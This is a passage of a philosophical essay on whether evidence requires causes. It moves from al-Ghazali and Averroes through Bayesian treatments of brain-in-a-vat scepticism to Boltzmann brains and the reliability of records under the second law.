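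But this shows only that nobody would believe anything for a reason in a world without causes. There might be such a world, so the argument doesn't show that there are causes. The sentence "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever somebody says it aloud, but it is often true. In the same way, the argument shows that the denier has no right to assert his view, not that the view is false. Sextus set the argument beside arguments on the other side and suspended judgement. He also compared sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they expel. A sceptic can argue that other people have no reason, by their own standards of evidence, to believe in causes, and need not accept those standards himself.

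The same question came up in a medieval dispute about knowledge. Late in the eleventh century the theologian al-Ghazali, in *Tahafut al-Falasifa (Incoherence of the Philosophers)*, denied that what we call causes are necessarily connected to their effects. Cotton burns when it touches fire, but God could keep the cotton from burning, or turn it to ash without any fire. Observation shows only that "one is with the other, not that it is by it". Al-Ghazali imagines a man, blind from birth, who gains his sight during the day and supposes that opening his eyes is enough to make him see colours. When the sun sets he discovers that he also needed its light. If the sun had never set, he might never have found out. Al-Ghazali thought the philosophers could likewise be missing a cause that is always present.

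Al-Ghazali anticipated an objection to this. If God can do anything, a man who left a book at home ought to say that, for all he knows, it has turned into a horse. Al-Ghazali answered that such things are possible, but God has created in us the knowledge that He will not do them. He added that when a possible course of events happens repeatedly, it becomes fixed in our minds.

In the twelfth century the philosopher Averroes replied in *Tahafut al Tahafut (The Incoherence of the Incoherence)* that "Denial of cause implies the denial of knowledge", because to understand a thing is to grasp it through its causes. He argued that anyone who denies that any knowledge is necessary must admit that this denial is not necessary knowledge either. Averroes also rejected "habit" as a substitute for causes. In his view, God cannot have habits, since a habit is something an agent acquires and, according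 to the Quran, God's ways do not change. What we call a habit in lifeless things is really their nature. And if the habit is only ours, everything we say about the world is supposition.

In *Al-Ghazâlî, Causality, and Knowledge*, Adamson points out that Averroes assumes both that we have knowledge and that it comes through causes. Al-Ghazali can accept this in a way, because he thinks God is the cause of everything and also the source of our certainty about it. Adamson therefore thinks Averroes comes close to begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* adds that Averroes's reply may not apply to al-Ghazali, who may have accepted that fire is some kind of cause and denied only that it acts, or that it is the sole agent of the burning.

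Averroes wanted certain knowledge of what must happen, and al-Ghazali's regularities can't provide that without God's help. But evidence doesn't need to provide certainty. A man can think it possible that his book is now a horse and still be almost sure that it isn't. Al-Ghazali's world even satisfies the broad causal requirement. If God brings about both the contact with fire and the burning, the two have a common cause, and each can be evidence of the other, just as the pictures on two television sets can.

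Averroes's charge does not apply to Hume either. Moad explains in *A Significant Difference Between al-Ghazālī and Hume on Causation* that al-Ghazali denied that created things are causes, whereas Hume analysed what the word "cause" means. On one of Hume's definitions, a cause is an object that comes just before another and next to it, where all objects like the first come just before and next to objects like the second. By that definition, fire causes burning if burning always follows it in this way. So someone who says that regularities are enough for evidence may only be disagreeing about whether causes are more than regularities. Averroes does establish that a person who gives up necessary knowledge cannot claim to *know for certain* that there are no necessary causes, but that person can still think it very probable that there are none.

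### Whether evidence of causes is circular

Sextus also turned the self-refutation argument against people who say that causes exist. If they give no cause for saying so, they are no more convincing than people who deny it. If they do give one, they assume what they were supposed to prove. This looks like a difficulty for any theory on which evidence requires causation, because it seems that we would need causes to have evidence of causes.

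The plain causal requirement creates no circle in ordinary cases. If fire does burn cotton, the ash on the table is an effect of the fire, so the ash is connected with the fact it is evidence for. The observer doesn't need to establish this connection beforehand, just as a thermometer works without a theory of heat.

The belief requirement does lead to a circle or a regress, because the observer must already have a justified belief about the causal connection. If that belief also needs evidence, she must already have a further causal belief, and so on, so she could never acquire her first one. The philosopher Avicenna, writing before al-Ghazali, described one way out. People notice that taking scammony, a plant resin, is regularly followed by the purging of bile, and they conclude that scammony causes it because they tacitly assume that regularities cannot be due to chance. This assumption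 gets us from regularities to causes, but it is itself a general claim about the world and can't come from regularities alone. A defender of the belief requirement has to say that we know something like it without evidence, as Kant and Russell each did in their own way. If we don't, it is simpler to drop the requirement.

A stranger problem is that, under the causal requirement, nothing could be evidence that there are no causes, because evidence has to be causally connected with something. A person who follows the rules of probability must expect new evidence, on average, to leave her confidence unchanged. If she is 50% confident of something and there is an even chance that the next observation will raise this to 60%, the alternative must be a fall to 40%. So if no observation could lower her confidence that there are causes, none could raise it either. A defender of the causal requirement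 who accepts this has to assume, rather than discover, that there are causes.

The probabilist can treat "fire makes cotton burn" as one hypothesis among others, and a well-designed experiment can favour it over the hypothesis that some third thing produces both the fire and the burning. But another rival hypothesis is that cotton always burns after touching fire and nothing makes it do so. This predicts exactly the same observations as "fire makes cotton burn", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, here too, the evidence does not change the relative probabilities of the two hypotheses.

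### A brain in a vat

The best-known sceptical hypothesis works the same way. Descartes imagined a powerful demon who deceives him about everything. In the modern version, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and a computer feeds it signals, so that it seems to be a person with a body, walking among trees. If the computer is good enough, the brain's experiences are exactly what an ordinary person's would be. Then

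P(experience | brain in a vat) = P(experience | ordinary world),

and the experience does not favour either hypothesis.

How strongly the orderliness of our experience counts against our being brains in vats depends on what we thought before having the experience. Suppose we start by giving the vat a probability of 1%, and think that only one in a thousand of the programmes a computer might run would produce experiences as orderly as ours, whereas an ordinary world is sure to. Orderly experience then raises the odds against the vat from 99 to 1 to 99,000 to 1. The sceptic can switch to the hypothesis that we are brains in vats whose computers run an orderly programme. That hypothesis predicts our experience with certainty, but it started out only a thousandth as probable, so the odds against it are still 99,000 to 1. If we had instead thought that anyone building such a machine would surely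 choose an orderly programme, the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1.

Roger White made a more unsettling point in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006). The hypothesis that a person seems to see her hand but has no hand entails that she seems to see one, so having the experience can only make the hypothesis *more* probable. Suppose that before she opens her eyes, she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will see a real hand and a 0.01% chance that she will seem to see one that isn't there. When she does seem to see a hand, the probability that it isn't there doubles to about 0.02%. The probability that she has a hand also rises, to almost 100%, and the ratio between the two is still 5,000 to 1. But she could not have used the experience to argue that she is not deceived in this way, and needed to have a reason to think so already.

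### Whether the brain has the same evidence

All these calculations treat the evidence as the experience itself, which a person and a brain in a vat have in common. On a causal account, they have different evidence. The person's experience is evidence of a tree because a tree causes it, while the brain's is caused by a computer and is evidence, if of anything, of what is happening in the computer. And if seeing requires the right kind of causal link, as Grice argued, then the person sees a tree and the brain only seems to. If the fact that she sees a tree is part of her evidence, then her evidence rules out the vat hypothesis, because the probability of that fact on the hypothesis is zero.

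In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson reaches a similar conclusion without a causal theory. He holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows and nothing else. An ordinary person knows that she has hands, so this is part of her evidence. The brain has no hands, so it knows at most that it seems to have them. The sceptic is therefore wrong to say that the two have the same evidence.

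One objection is that the subject can't tell which case she is in, though she surely could if her evidence were different. Williamson replies that this assumes we can always know what our evidence is, and he argues that we can't always know such things, even about our own feelings. Imagine a woman who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and who warms up so slowly that she can't notice any change from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she can know that she does. If she knows it at one moment, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise she would be almost as confident then, and mistaken, so her confidence now would be too unreliable to count as knowledge. But if she still feels cold, she can know that too, and the same reasoning applies to the next millisecond. Repeating this all morning, we would conclude that she feels cold at noon. Since she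 doesn't, there must be some moment when she feels cold and can't know it.

The objection also assumes that because the brain in the vat cannot tell that it is not an ordinary person, an ordinary person cannot tell that she is not a brain in a vat. That does not follow. A sleeper often can't tell that he is dreaming, but that is no reason to think that people who are awake can't tell they are awake.

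Many philosophers are still dissatisfied, because the brain seems to be just as reasonable as we are. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised this objection in 1983 against theories on which justification depends on how reliable a person's methods are. The brain reads its instruments, checks its calculations and changes its mind when it should. Williamson's defenders say that it has an excuse for its beliefs but no justification. The same disagreement arises, on a smaller scale, over the meteorologist whose colleague tampered with her barometer. The barometer no longer indicated storms, but it was still reasonable for her to expect one.

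I think the causal account and Williamson's each offer at most a defence against the sceptic. If we do see trees and do know that we have hands, then our evidence is better than that of a brain in a vat, and the sceptic can't assume otherwise. But someone who is unsure whether she is a brain in a vat gets no help from learning that her evidence is excellent if she isn't one.

### The better explanation

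Jonathan Vogel, in "Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation" (1990), argues that we have a reason to prefer the ordinary world hypothesis that does not depend on our already being in the ordinary world. The sceptic's best hypothesis copies the structure of the world into the computer, so that for every tree there is a file that affects the brain's experience just as the tree would. Vogel thinks this is a worse explanation. Two trees can't stand in the same place at the same time, and this needs no further explanation because it follows from what trees and places are. But two files could contain the same coordinates, so if the brain never seems to see two trees in one place, the computer must have an extra rule to prevent it. The sceptic therefore needs additional laws to explain what the ordinary hypothesis explains by geometry.

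Vogel seems right that the computer needs the extra rule. But the sceptic's hypothesis includes that rule, so it predicts our experiences as well as the ordinary one does. His argument can therefore affect the result only through the starting probabilities, by giving us a reason to think that hypotheses with fewer independent laws are more probable. A sceptic will ask what justifies that preference, and the justification can't come from experience.

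Under both of Vogel's hypotheses, our experiences have a cause. We could also suppose that our experiences have no cause and occur by chance. If a random process had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the image of a particular desk lamp at each glance, it would produce that image in twenty consecutive glances only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. This seems to rule out chance, unless there have been an enormous number of attempts.

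### Brains that form by chance

Some cosmological theories do allow that many attempts. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same on a large scale, and a gas left alone drifts towards the state in which its entropy is highest. Now and then, though, the particles happen to fall into a more orderly arrangement, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the size of the drop in entropy. Given enough time, they will form a working brain with memories of a childhood that never happened. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our whole part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation.

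Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that in empty space at the temperature our universe may eventually reach, Boltzmann brains would form at a rate of about e to the power of −10⁶⁶, which is so small that the units don't matter. A region as large as the one we can observe, lasting only as long as the universe has so far, would almost certainly never contain one. If it lasted for e to the power of 10¹²² seconds, Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers, of whom Carroll allows at most 10¹²⁴. The standard model of cosmology arguably predicts a universe that lasts long enough, although Carroll suspects that, on some interpretations of quantum theory, empty space would eventually stop fluctuating.

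A common reply is that such theories must be false, because they imply that a typical observer is a Boltzmann brain, and we are not Boltzmann brains. One of Carroll's objections is that this reply assumes we are typical of all observers, which would let us settle questions about the universe without observing it. For example, if we began by thinking there was a 50% chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants, the same reasoning would reduce that chance to less than 1% merely because we are human.

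The other reason is that we don't have the evidence the reply needs. In a universe that fluctuates for long enough, arms, offices and telescopes form by chance far more often than whole universes do. So a person doesn't get that evidence from having arms and an office, or from a telescope that still detects radiation from the big bang. Richard Feynman noted that if our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should expect disorder wherever we look next. She may then look again and find the radiation still there, but Carroll answers that nearly all observers who remember having just looked again would be fluctuations, and so would their memories of looking.

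Carroll objects that these theories are "cognitively unstable". Someone accepts such a theory because of the experiments and calculations she remembers, but the theory implies that her memories almost certainly formed by chance and record no experiments. Believing the theory therefore removes her reason for believing it. Causal theorists and probabilists can agree about this, because memories that formed by chance have no causal connection with the past and don't vary with it.

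Carroll says this does not show the theories to be false. Someone who believes them, like someone who denies causes, loses the right to assert her view, but the view might still be true. He recommends giving the theories a starting probability of zero, or close to it, even before anyone has gathered evidence against them, partly on the pragmatic ground that we can't do science otherwise.

### Which moment to start from

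Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, ask what the physics implies by itself. Boltzmann's theory treats past and future alike. If all we know is that entropy is low at a certain moment, we should expect it to be higher afterwards and also higher *before*. So the answer depends on which moments we take as known:

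- If we start only from the present, when entropy is low, the past was probably more disordered, and our records of it are accidents. This is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.
- If we start only from a big bang with very low entropy, entropy has been rising ever since. This gives us the second law of thermodynamics, on which entropy increases with time.
- If we start from both, the Boltzmann brain hypothesis can be ruled out, although for some values entropy would still have been slightly higher in the very recent past.

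Physics does not determine which to choose. Wolpert and colleagues say that good Bayesian reasoning uses everything we are confident of, and so should use both moments. But our confidence about the big bang comes from records, and we must already trust those records to have it.

Records depend on the second law. One example they give is a line of footprints on a smooth beach. The footprints are evidence that somebody walked there only if the beach did not get its shape by chance from something more disordered, and the second law is our reason for thinking that it didn't. Yet our evidence for the second law consists of records of past experiments. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024), an earlier paper on the problem, raises the same difficulty by asking how we know that these are records of the past at all.

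Wolpert and colleagues show with a short calculation that when two claims each make the other nearly certain, this circle proves only that they are about equally probable. Both could be 99% probable, or both 0.1%. Hume's Uniformity Principle and the success of our past predictions are related in much the same way.

They treat Carroll's kind of instability similarly. Let R be the claim that our records are reliable, and B the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. By the rules of probability,

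P(R)/P(B) = P(R|B)/P(B|R).

Suppose that B is 99% probable if our records are reliable (R), and that R is only 1% probable if B is true. Then R is only 1/99 as probable as B, so its probability can't be much more than 1%. Anyone who is confident of her records must therefore reject one of the two suppositions. Accepting both would make her opinions inconsistent, but that doesn't show that B is false. The obvious one to reject is the first, since our records include evidence of a low-entropy big bang.

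Wolpert and colleagues also describe a stable hypothesis. Suppose the universe reached its lowest entropy by chance in the year 1000, and entropy has been rising since. Every laboratory notebook would then be reliable, and so would the physics we learned from them. But anything that seems older, such as a Roman coin or a dinosaur bone, would be the product of chance. A person could believe this and still trust all the experiments that led her to it. To reject it, she has to either trust traces of the time before 1000 or assume from the start that the universe is very unlikely to produce so many convincing Roman coins by accident.
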